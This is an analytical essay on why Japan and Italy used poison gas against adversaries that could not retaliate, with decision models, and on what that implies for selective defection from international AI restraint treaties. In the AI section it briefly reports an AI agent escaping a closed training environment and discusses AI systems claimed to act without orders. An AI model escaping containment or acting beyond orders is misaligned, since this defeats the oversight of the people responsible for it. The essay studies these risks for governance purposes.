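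Other claims failed for different reasons. Five plaintiffs lost in May 2003, although the court found that the army had dumped the weapons illegally. They lost again in March 2007. Their lawyer told China Daily (2007) that the High Court said Japan could not have cleared weapons on Chinese territory. In May 2010 the District Court rejected a claim by 48 people over the Qiqihar accident. According to *Victims still suffer from chemical weapon left by Japan*, the court accepted that the gas had harmed them but held that the weapons were too widely scattered for Japan to give one place priority. SHINE's *Mustard gas poison claim rejected by Tokyo court* reports that two boys injured in Dunhua lost because Japan had already begun its clean-up.

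The Japanese government therefore accepts a duty to remove the gas but not to compensate the people it injures. It maintains that the 1972 communiqué restoring relations with China settled all claims from the war. The Namibian's *Japan court rejects germ warfare compensation* noted after the 2005 ruling that the government had never officially acknowledged Japan's germ warfare.

### Did impunity weaken the ban?

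Guillemin argues that the failure to prosecute in Tokyo did lasting harm. A trial would have shown the world what germ weapons had done in China and might have made their use a recognised crime. Instead, she writes, states built up chemical and biological weapons with few restraints until the Cold War ended, and later victims, many as defenceless as the Chinese had been, had no precedent to rely on. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq attacked Kurdish villages with nerve gas in the 1980s.

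Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union probably produced both the failure to prosecute in Tokyo and the Cold War stockpiles. Guillemin herself says that it helped turn the Americans against prosecution. The failure to prosecute does not explain the stockpiles very well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had programmes before 1945, and at the end of the war they captured German nerve agents far deadlier than anything Japan had made. Each side then feared falling behind the other. The Geneva Protocol also allowed states to keep these weapons, so convicting Hata for using gas in China would not have made the stockpiles illegal.

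The ban also became much stronger while Ishii's men remained free. President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or keeping them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical weapons and added inspectors. It applies in all circumstances, so a party may not use gas even in retaliation. It also forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare, which would have ruled out the Japanese generals' argument about sneezing gas.

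The 1972 convention had no inspectors, however, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ programme after signing it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992. Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could avoid detection, which probably mattered more to them than what had happened to Ishii.

Guillemin's point about precedent is stronger. The American trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg produced a code on medical experiments that ethicists still use, and the Tokyo trial left nothing comparable on gas or germs. But nobody had stood trial for Italy's earlier gas attacks in Ethiopia either. And even without a precedent from Tokyo, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid to death in 2010 for the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. The court could try him because his government had fallen, as Japan's had in 1945. A conviction in Tokyo might have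 encouraged later prosecutors, but it would have done less to deter a ruler who expected to stay in power.

### The Korean War allegations

The immunity deal did more obvious damage during the Korean War. In February 1952 North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. An international commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham visited that summer and endorsed the charge. It relied heavily on Chinese and North Korean witnesses and on the confessions of captured American airmen, who withdrew them after their release.

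The commission saw similarities to Japan's wartime methods and cited Chen Wengui's report on Changde as evidence of them. The suspicion was reasonable up to a point. The Americans had protected Ishii and dismissed the Khabarovsk trial as propaganda, so people who knew about the trial had reason to doubt American denials of the Korean charges.

The charges were probably false. The United States proposed a Red Cross investigation, but China and North Korea refused it. In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published Soviet documents from 1953 that called the accusations fictitious and described how Soviet advisers had helped create false plague sites. Some historians who believe the charges have questioned the origin of these documents, which are handwritten copies. But Wu Zhili, who had been in charge of health for the Chinese forces in Korea, also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published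 in 2013.

The Communist governments' false charge of germ warfare may also have harmed Japan's victims, because it gave Western readers another reason to dismiss the true charge against Japan.

### What can an attacked country do now?

China asked the League of Nations for neutral observers in 1938 and did not get them. Under the 1993 convention, a state that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can ask for protective equipment and medical help, and the OPCW's director-general must open an investigation within 24 hours of the request. A state can also demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere on another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

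The arrangements for germ weapons are much weaker. A state can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The convention's promise of assistance also depends on the Council first deciding that the state is in danger.

The war in Ukraine shows how the chemical provisions work against a powerful country. Ukraine invited OPCW experts to examine evidence from the front line, and in November 2024 they reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. Further reports in February and June 2025 also confirmed riot control agents. By 2026, Ukraine itself had recorded more than 13,300 uses of chemical munitions by Russian forces, most of them since 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Russia has used chemical agents over 13,300 times on battlefield* (2026).

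This is a real improvement on the League's response in 1938, but the experts' mandate was only to identify the chemicals, not who had used them. The Delegation of Japan to the OPCW (2025) could therefore say only that the findings "may indicate" Russian use. Japan has also contributed to a fund for assistance and protection, but its latest contribution, about 85,000 euros, was tiny for a war of this size.

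Even when the OPCW names a culprit, it can take years to do so. Its investigators' fifth report on Syria, which Japan welcomed in March 2026, linked the Syrian air force to a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita. The OPCW had removed Syria's voting rights in 2021, but L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that the first such destruction on Syrian soil in over a decade began only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

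Ukraine asked for an independent investigation mechanism on 7 July 2025. In March 2026 Japan's ambassador to the OPCW regretted that Russia had still given no credible answer (Michii, 2026, *Statement*).

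## Does fear of retaliation protect only those who can retaliate?

Ukraine has no chemical weapons, so it depends on other governments to punish Russia for using them, much as China did in 1938. Many countries without chemical weapons have never suffered a gas attack, so fear of retaliation cannot be the only protection. But this fear best explains which enemies Japan and Italy attacked with gas in the 1930s and 1940s.

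### A simple model

Suppose a state is deciding whether to use a banned weapon. It weighs what it expects to gain against what it expects to lose, and uses the weapon if

B > p × R + N

B is the military gain, p is the chance of retaliation, and R is the damage it would do. N covers the drawbacks of breaking the rule that apply whoever the victim is, such as condemnation abroad or officers' own distaste for the weapon. The formula isn't specific to gas, so it could also describe a breach of an AI agreement.

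The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities for the 1940s. In every row B is 10, R is 100 and N is 2.

| Victim | p | Expected cost | Does use pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, with no protector | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| China, with a threat that Japan barely believes | 0.05 | 7 | Yes |
| China, with a threat that Japan takes more seriously | 0.08 | 10 | No |
| United States | 0.9 | 92 | No |

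The break-even chance is (B − N) ÷ R, which is 8 per cent here, so a protector's threat works if the attacker sees at least that chance that the protector will carry it out. This threshold looks low, but it rises as R falls. In 1942 the United States was poorly placed to carry out Roosevelt's threat. If that cut R to 40, Japan would have kept using gas unless it saw at least a 20 per cent chance of retaliation. The capture of the Marianas in 1944 raised R and probably p too, and around that time Tokyo stopped the use of Red agent at Hengyang.

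B also varied. American soldiers had masks, so Japan stood to gain less by using gas on them. If masks cut B to 4, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation would have been enough to deter Japan. If they cut it below 2, N alone would have been enough. But a state close to defeat may put B at 50, and deterring it would then take a 48 per cent chance of retaliation.

A weapon that can be used secretly lowers p, the chance of retaliation, even against a strong enemy. The victim has to notice the attack, blame the right country and then decide to respond. If the chance of correct blame is 20 per cent and the chance of a response after that is 30 per cent, p is only 6 per cent, and the attacker can expect to gain from using the weapon. The germ attack on Soviet troops at Nomonhan may be an example.

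For a country with neither gas nor a protector, p is zero, so its protection depends entirely on N. In the example, N would have to rise from 2 to 10 before the rule alone protected such a country.

### Why might nobody punish a breach?

A country that cannot retaliate needs another country to do it, but each government would prefer to leave the job to the others. Suppose ten states would each gain 1 if a breach were punished, because they are all safer if the rule survives, but the state that punishes it would lose 3. A state acting alone would be worse off by 2, so none of them acts, even though the ten together would be better off by 7 if one did.

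In theory, sharing the burden would solve the problem. Ten states would bear 0.3 each, and even in a group of four, each would bear 0.75 and still benefit overall. But each member would do better still by staying out while the others acted. Sharing therefore works only if states commit themselves in advance and hold one another to it. The League of Nations was supposed to provide that commitment. But in September 1938 its Council told members that they could impose sanctions on Japan individually, which left each in the position of a state acting alone.

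A state may still threaten to retaliate for an attack on another state if it has enough at stake. Britain badly needed the Soviet Union to survive, and in May 1942 Churchill threatened to use gas against Germany if Germany used it on the Soviets. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro found strong opposition among Britain's military leaders (*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, 1994). The chiefs of staff feared that the promise might start a gas war at once, and many military leaders objected that Britain could not check whether a Soviet claim of German gas use was true.

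Britain did much less for China. That same year it received reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas there. The army thought it best to ignore them, because British retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. They did so on 28 June, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when Britain still had good reason to avoid anything that might lead Germany to use gas there. Legro attributes the refusal to a military culture that disliked gas, but fear of German retaliation could also explain it.

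In December 1940, after reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation. The War Office refused, because drawing attention to gas without retaliating might persuade Germany that Britain was afraid of a gas war. It instructed that if Italy did use gas, "Publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact".

A bystander may therefore not only fail to punish a breach but also doubt good evidence of it, because a government that admits it has seen a breach must either punish it or look weak. Roosevelt's belief that local commanders were responsible for the gas attacks in China was convenient for the same reason.

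Such behaviour can weaken the rule for everybody. In 2013, the political scientist Richard Price argued in The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* that when a state breaks a taboo, somebody must uphold it or violations may become routine. He noted that the Reagan administration had largely played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s.

Outsiders are not always so passive. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of attacks on civilians in wars between states, argues that belligerents obey the law when they expect strong enough coercion from third parties. This agrees with the model, in which p can come from anybody, but it does little to protect a victim whose potential protectors have more urgent worries.

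### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Ethiopia had this problem before China did. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935 with about 110,000 soldiers. Ethiopia had roughly 800,000, but most of them carried traditional weapons such as spears, and Italy controlled the air. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) points out that both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Italy had ratified it in 1928, and Ethiopia had joined on 20 September 1935, thirteen days before the invasion.

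Italy does not seem to have used gas at first, and a report of chlorine in October is unreliable. In December an Ethiopian offensive blunted the Italian advance and cut some Italian supply lines. Italian aircraft then dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley. Ethiopia dated this to 22 December in a list it sent to the League. The aircraft soon began using mustard gas, first in bombs and later from spray tanks. Many Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and sandals or went barefoot, so the mustard easily reached their skin.

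An American intelligence bulletin of 1941 listed 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs of diphenylchloroarsine, which is chemically similar to Red agent. A Soviet estimate put chemical casualties at 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that mustard had killed tens of thousands, which exceeds the Soviet figure even if all 15,000 casualties died. Grip and Hart doubt that anybody will ever establish accurate numbers.

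The last report of gas in the war itself dates from April 1936, but Italy still used it afterward. The New York Review of Books describes how Italian forces used mustard gas in the spring of 1939 to drive resistance fighters, their families and other villagers out of a cave. Well over a thousand people probably died, either from the gas or in executions after they surrendered. Like the victims in the tunnels at Beitan, they had taken shelter in an enclosed space, where gas is especially dangerous.

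Italy's behaviour fits the model well. Ethiopia could not retaliate, so p was close to zero from the first day. But Italy apparently waited eleven weeks to use gas, until its offensive was in trouble and gas would be more useful.

Italy and Japan still seem to have expected some penalty for breaking the rule, since they took the trouble to justify or hide their use of gas. Italy argued that gas was a lawful response to Ethiopian war crimes, including the use of dumdum bullets, although the Protocol's text contains no such exception. Italian troops also forced some captured foreign medical staff to sign statements denying that Italy had used gas, and Italy did not officially admit using it until 1996. Japan also denied its gas attacks and told officers to burn their plans.

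The penalty Italy feared was never large enough to deter it. Haile Selassie accused the League of breaking Article 16 of its Covenant, under which a member that went to war in breach of its obligations had committed an act of war against all the others. He also complained that Italy could still send troops and supplies through the Suez Canal. Retaliation did not have to involve gas, and closing the canal would have badly hurt an army supplied by sea. But Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany, so they had much to lose by punishing it.

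Italy later fought Britain, which could retaliate. British troops in Libya captured 96 drums near Benghazi that they suspected held mustard, a blister agent. Italy therefore apparently had the agent within reach of the fighting but did not use it against the British.

### Do treaties make retaliation work better?

The most systematic evidence on retaliation comes from political scientist James Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), which covers every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and examined how each side treated the other in nine areas of law, such as prisoners, bombing, and gas and germ weapons. His team scored the severity and frequency of violations, and grouped the scores for eight of these areas into four levels of compliance.

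*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that enemies tended to comply to a similar degree, with the two sides no more than one level of compliance apart in over 90 per cent of cases. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded at least a quarter more strongly to the other's violations, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Ratifying a treaty made democracies more likely to obey it but did not change how other states behaved. The scores describe whole wars, so they cannot show whether a particular act was a response to another.

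States obeyed the rules on gas and germ weapons better than they obeyed the other laws of war. Morrow thinks this is because soldiers cannot use such weapons until their commanders issue them, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. At least one side broke these rules in 23 of 102 pairs of enemies, but both sides broke them in only nine. Where either side had used gas or germs, the two sides' conduct differed more than in any other area of law.

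These figures make the record look better than it was, because they count both sides as obeying the rule if the standard histories mention no use of gas in a war, even if neither side had any gas. The data also seem to record some violation by China, because Japan's gas attacks on China are missing from Morrow's list of cases in which one side complied fully while the other committed frequent major violations. China had no gas weapons, so this may be a mistake. If it is, gas warfare was even more one-sided than the totals suggest.

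Morrow found that the relative strength of the two sides had little effect on compliance, although stronger states committed somewhat more violations when the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. This does not contradict the retaliation model, because general military strength is a poor measure of the ability to retaliate with gas. China, for example, had a huge army but no gas.

He also looked at seventeen violations that came early in a war and that his statistics had not predicted, including Japan's use of gas in China. He judged that in at least eleven of them, including Japan's, the attacker stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. This supports his theory that states break rules when doing so gives them a clear advantage. The support would be stronger if he had made the judgements without knowing how each war went.

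Ratification does not explain which enemies Japan and Italy attacked with gas:

| Attacker and enemy | Both bound by the Geneva Protocol? | Could the enemy retaliate with gas? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italy and Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan and China | No | No | Yes |
| Japan and the United States | No | Yes | Almost never |

Italy shared the treaty with both of its enemies and Japan shared it with neither, but each used gas on the enemy that could not retaliate. This does not refute Morrow's findings, which are averages over many wars. In the published version of his book, Morrow (2014) writes that the threat of reciprocity enforces restraint when self-control fails. Joining the Protocol gave Ethiopia the right to complain but no means to retaliate. In the model's terms, a shared treaty can raise p only if somebody is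 able and willing to respond.

### Was the taboo weaker for some victims?

Other scholars think fear of retaliation leaves too much unexplained. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald list wars in which states did not use gas although they had no reason to fear gas in return, including the Korean War, the French war in Algeria and the Vietnam War. They conclude that this restraint must have been partly due to a taboo against chemical weapons. American forces did use tear gas in Vietnam, so that example holds only for deadlier agents.

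One of their examples is the American decision not to use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. They write that there was no threat of retaliation. That claim is too strong, because the United States feared that Germany would use gas in Europe. But the United States still held back after Germany surrendered, when it had much less to fear. Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first probably mattered.

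Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared gas more than other terrible weapons. Soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against most new weapons of the time, and governments showed no comparable restraint about fire raids, which killed enormous numbers of people. The fear came partly from lobbying after the First World War, when chemical companies and gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This unintentionally strengthened the case for a ban. R therefore depends partly on belief, and propaganda and the taboo itself can raise it.

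The taboo did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 declaration applied only between its parties, a limit that Price and Tannenwald connect with the idea of a society of "civilised" states. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed, who claimed that gas was kinder than shells and bayonets, objected that the treaty would stop the United States from using gas on "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". A decade later, Italy argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation".

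If they are right, N depends on the victim. Suppose Italian leaders put N at 2 for Ethiopians and 12 for the British. If B is 10, they would use gas on Ethiopia but not on Britain, even if neither could retaliate. This explains Italy's behaviour as well as the retaliation model does, and Italy's statements support it. But Italy also defended its use of gas as a response to atrocities, which would have been unnecessary if other governments had accepted that the rule did not protect Ethiopians.

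Japan is a harder case for this theory. Price and Tannenwald call Ethiopia and the Iran–Iraq War the two most significant violations of the taboo since the First World War, leaving out Japan's gas attacks in China. Japanese officers may well have valued Chinese lives less than American ones, and a lower N would help explain why they used gas so freely in China. But it cannot explain the ban at Hengyang, where the victims were still Chinese and nothing suggests that Japanese leaders had come to respect them more.

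### Did the armies simply differ?

Legro argues that a military's beliefs about the right way to fight shape what its government wants. A military that dislikes a weapon will neglect it and play down incidents that might lead to its use. He compared Britain and Germany in submarine warfare, bombing and gas warfare during the Second World War, and his theory matches what happened in all seven situations he examined.

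Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German planners wanted fast armoured attacks, which gas would have slowed. Both sides also let serious incidents pass. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and caused several German casualties. The German army assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered this, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to keep the gas secret.

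The Jaslo incident complicates the retaliation model because Germany held back even though it had gas and a good excuse to use it. A country that can retaliate will not always do so, and an attacker who puts the probability of retaliation, p, at 0.9 may be greatly overestimating it. But fear of retaliation could also explain Germany's restraint, since Britain and France had just entered the war and could have responded with gas.

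Military culture explains less about Japan. Many Japanese commanders at first disliked gas, much as British officers did, but their dislike mattered little once gas seemed likely to save Japanese lives. Culture also cannot easily explain why the army shelled Yichang with gas in October 1941 but forbade gas against the Americans two months later. The same difficulty arises with Italy, which used gas against Ethiopia but not against Britain.

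In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro argues that the cultures of government organisations shape what states want. He did not design his theory to explain why an army treats two enemies differently, but it can work alongside an explanation based on fear of retaliation. Culture helps explain whether an army wants to use gas, and fear of retaliation helps explain where it dares to.

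### What can two cases not prove?

Both countries used gas on an enemy that could not retaliate but not on one that could, but the enemies also differed in other ways. Britain and the United States had masks, strong industries and a place among the powers that called themselves civilised. Ethiopia had none of these, and China had too few masks and too little industry. A low B or a high N against the stronger enemy would therefore explain the pattern almost as well as a high p. Hengyang helps separate these explanations, but it was a single decision made late in a war that Japan was losing.

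Japan and Italy are also well known in this field because they used gas, so looking only at them makes weakness seem more dangerous than it usually is. In 79 of Morrow's 102 pairs, neither side used gas or germ weapons, and in some of those wars one side could have used them with little to fear. We cannot learn from Japan and Italy alone how often a strong state spares a weak one, or why.

The Ethiopian and Chinese cases are also not fully independent. Japan went to war in China fourteen months after Italy's victory, when every government knew how little Italy had suffered for using gas. If Japanese planners learned from this, then the League's failure in Ethiopia helped cause the attacks in China.

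One weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If Japan had used gas in the Marianas, one could say that desperation had raised B. Such explanations are useful only when evidence from the time shows what leaders believed about the gains and dangers. Hata's diary provides some of that evidence for Japan. The Italian case needs similar records from Rome to show whether Mussolini and his generals spared the British because they feared British gas or for some other reason.

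## How would selective defection affect an AI restraint agreement?

Selective defection means breaking a rule against some parties while keeping it towards others. Japan could use gas on Chinese troops without harming Americans. Under an AI restraint agreement, states or companies accept limits on building or using certain AI systems, and only some breaches could be targeted in this way. A state that builds a system nobody can control endangers every country, so every country has a reason to object. But if a state uses a permitted system to shut down a weak neighbour's power grid, only the neighbour suffers. Selective defection is therefore mainly a danger to rules on use, while the most developed proposals of 2025 and 2026 are mainly about building.

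### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits computing power. It bans any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit to train, respectively. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

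The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical monitoring body. The Council could admit other members, but parties outside the Council could only recommend amendments. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities" and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

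On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something much looser in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September it paused work on its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

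The proposal does not set the first limit, and Constantin points out that it names no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards would constrain companies if somebody enforced it. But companies cannot defect from the first limit until someone sets it at a specific number.

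The United Nations' work on autonomous weapons concerns systems that an army could aim at one particular enemy. A group of government experts has been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties in 2024. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description was provisional because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed.

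The experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Governments then met in November and agreed mainly to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the result, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. States that could use autonomous weapons on weaker enemies were therefore among those resisting firm rules. An army might also claim that a machine built to blind or disable people fell outside rules on "lethal" weapons, much as Japan's generals argued that Red agent was not poison gas because it did not kill.

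### Why do rules on building and use fail differently?

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. China had trouble at the League of Nations because members could tolerate gas attacks that did not threaten them. A rule on building superhuman AI would avoid much of this problem among governments that believe MIRI's claim, because a violation anywhere would threaten them too, and they would not need sympathy for a distant victim to act.

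Some governments may not believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues themselves write that a superintelligence under somebody's control might bring unrivalled economic and military power. A government that expected to keep control would be tempted to build one, and its rivals would fear defeat rather than extinction. Either fear would give other strong states good reason to object, so they are unlikely to be indifferent if a government breaks a rule against building superintelligence.

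Strong states could still enforce such a rule unequally. The draft treaty allows "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on chips, against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. Bombing a data centre in a small country would be far safer than bombing one in the United States or China. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a small state could not easily argue that its aim was harmless.

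A strong state might use the treaty as a pretext for an attack. To guard against this, Scher and colleagues' draft makes force a last resort, requires a public explanation, forbids annexation and regime change, and has the Executive Council review every action. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The draft offers much less protection against attacks with AI systems that it permits, because its Protective Actions may be used only to prevent superintelligence. In an appendix on how governments might build up to the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, healthcare networks and election systems. Taken literally, the promise would protect every country. But a third country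 would have no clear right to complain if it were broken, because the two powers would have made it to each other, and they could later claim that it covered only attacks on each other. The Geneva Protocol, which bound its parties only "as between themselves", had the same weakness.

Use is also harder to check than training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas an attack with a finished model might need far fewer. Rules on training and rules on use also overlap, because a model that can do AI research can help build its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to help much with this. Models have become much better at research since, so a treaty that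 monitored only training would miss more now than it would have then.

### A breach against a weak state

Suppose two strong states, A and B, and a weak state, C, have promised not to attack one another's infrastructure with AI. A and B have also agreed to limit the AI systems they build. The numbers below are only illustrative.

B does not know why A keeps its promises. B thinks A is equally likely to keep them on principle or only when breaking them is risky. B also estimates a 20 per cent chance that A will see a safe opportunity to cheat it in the coming year. Only a merely prudent A would take that opportunity, so B puts its risk of being cheated that year at 10 per cent.

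Then A uses AI to shut down C's power grid. A principled state would not have done this, so B concludes that A is merely prudent and doubles its estimate of the risk to 20 per cent. A's ability to hurt B has not changed, but B can no longer rely on A's good faith for any of its safety and must depend wholly on its own ability to detect a breach and retaliate.

The effect depends on how much B trusted A before. If B had been 90 per cent sure that A was principled, its estimate would have risen from 2 to 20 per cent. If B had never trusted A at all, its estimate would not have changed. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for governments that do not trust each other, so an attack on C should damage it less than it would damage a looser arrangement that depended on goodwill.

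A might also be a third kind of state, one that keeps its word to equals but not to countries it looks down on. Italy described Ethiopia in almost those terms. If B initially thought all three kinds equally likely, its estimate would rise only from about 7 to 10 per cent. This explanation might be correct, and B's leaders would find it comforting, but relying on it would be risky because A could stop regarding B as an equal if B fell behind.

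A could also claim that its AI system had acted without orders, much as Roosevelt and his advisers blamed local commanders for Japan's gas attacks. The excuse would be more believable for AI, since OpenAI has already reported an agent that escaped from its training environment. B could test the claim by asking A to hand over the system's records and pay for the damage. A refusal would be evidence against an accident, though not proof that A had ordered the attack.

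### Should B ignore, punish or copy the breach?

Suppose B would lose 100 if A cheated it or left the agreement. B could pay 4 for better monitoring, which would halve A's opportunities to cheat safely. B could also punish A. It would lose 5 in trade, but A would be more careful after seeing B react. Or B could copy A and attack a weak neighbour of its own. B would gain 5, but A would trust B less and prepare to cheat first.

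| B's response | Cost now | Chance that A cheats B | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the attack | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| Ignore it but improve monitoring | 4 | 10% | 14 |
| Punish A | 5 | 12% | 17 |
| Punish A and improve monitoring | 9 | 6% | 15 |
| Copy A | −5 | 28% | 23 |

B does best by protecting itself and doing nothing to help C. Punishing A as well would make B slightly worse off, because most of the benefit would go to C and other weak states. Different numbers could reverse this order, but Britain's reluctance to act over gas in China showed that the problem is real.

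The table also assumes that A accepts its punishment and stays in the agreement. If there were more than about a 3.4 per cent chance that A would walk out, punishing A would be worse for B than ignoring the attack. So the more valuable the agreement is to B, the less willing B will be to risk it to protect C. If the agreement were all that prevented human extinction, B might tolerate almost anything A did to weaker states, and A would know it. A successful treaty on building could therefore make selective defection in use more likely.

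The result would change if other states shared the burden of punishing A and so reduced B's loss from doing it from 5 to 2. B's total loss from punishing A and improving monitoring would then be 12, which is less than its loss from monitoring alone, but only if the chance that A would leave stayed below about 2 per cent.

Copying would become B's best choice only if it gained more than 14 from its own attack. That might happen in a war, or if B saw A gaining a lasting advantage from attacks on weak states. B might also leave the agreement first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months and would make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. This would be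 a strong deterrent if other countries could enforce it against a state as powerful as B.

### Would the breach spread?

Breaking a limit on the use of AI could also speed up AI development, because a successful attack gives the attacker experience. The Wuhan campaign gave the Japanese army examples for its training manual. An AI attack on C would likewise show A which methods worked, and A could use the records to train better systems. Other states might then acquire the results, as the United States acquired the findings of Ishii's doctors.

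The attack also gives other states an excuse, as Japan's gas attacks on China did for the American officers who wanted to use gas on Japan. Scher and colleagues mention a more recent example from arms control. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. The case shows how one party's breach can become another's reason to leave, although it was not selective defection, since the alleged violations threatened strong states. Scher and colleagues fear the same chain of withdrawals from an AI treaty.

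There is also a strong case that restraint between powerful states can survive such breaches. Japan's gas attacks in China never led to a gas war with the United States, and Britain and Germany avoided one despite the incidents at Jaslo and Bari. In both cases restraint depended largely on what each side could do to the other, and an attack on a third country did not change that. On this view, A and B could keep an AI agreement for many years while A mistreated C, and the agreement would still be worth having.

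The wartime evidence favours the second view for relations between strong states, but only while both sides can retaliate. American planners seriously considered using gas in 1945, once they had little retaliation left to fear. For weaker states the first view is more convincing, since Japan had little reason to fear the League after Italy went unpunished.

States would probably defect selectively from rules on using AI. States A and B could avoid attacking each other's power grids out of mutual fear while feeling free to attack weaker countries. Rules on building AI are less likely to survive a loss of trust, because a state that secretly gained a large enough lead might be able to prevent retaliation altogether. B could reasonably decide not to wait to find out whether A was seeking such a lead.

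### Where does the comparison with gas fail?

Gas left evidence that doctors and chemists could examine. If C's hospital computers failed, its government might not know whether the cause was an attack, a criminal gang or a faulty update, and A could route an attack through machines in another country. In this respect, the attack would resemble Ishii's use of plague more than the use of gas. Large data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues write that satellites can identify those with more than 10,000 leading chips by their size, electrical equipment and heat. Governments would therefore find it easier to prove a breach of this kind, which would threaten them all, than an attack that hurt only C.

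The United States could have retaliated in kind against a Japanese gas attack. But if MIRI is right about the danger, a country cannot protect itself from a rival's dangerous superintelligence by building another. The draft treaty relies instead on sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force, though two nuclear powers would have good reason to hesitate before bombing each other's data centres.

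Finke discusses a better form of retaliation, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. But he assumes in his analysis that no such system exists. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those that lack it, which he considers uncertain. If AI made A less dependent on other countries' goods and workers, A would have less to lose by attacking C.

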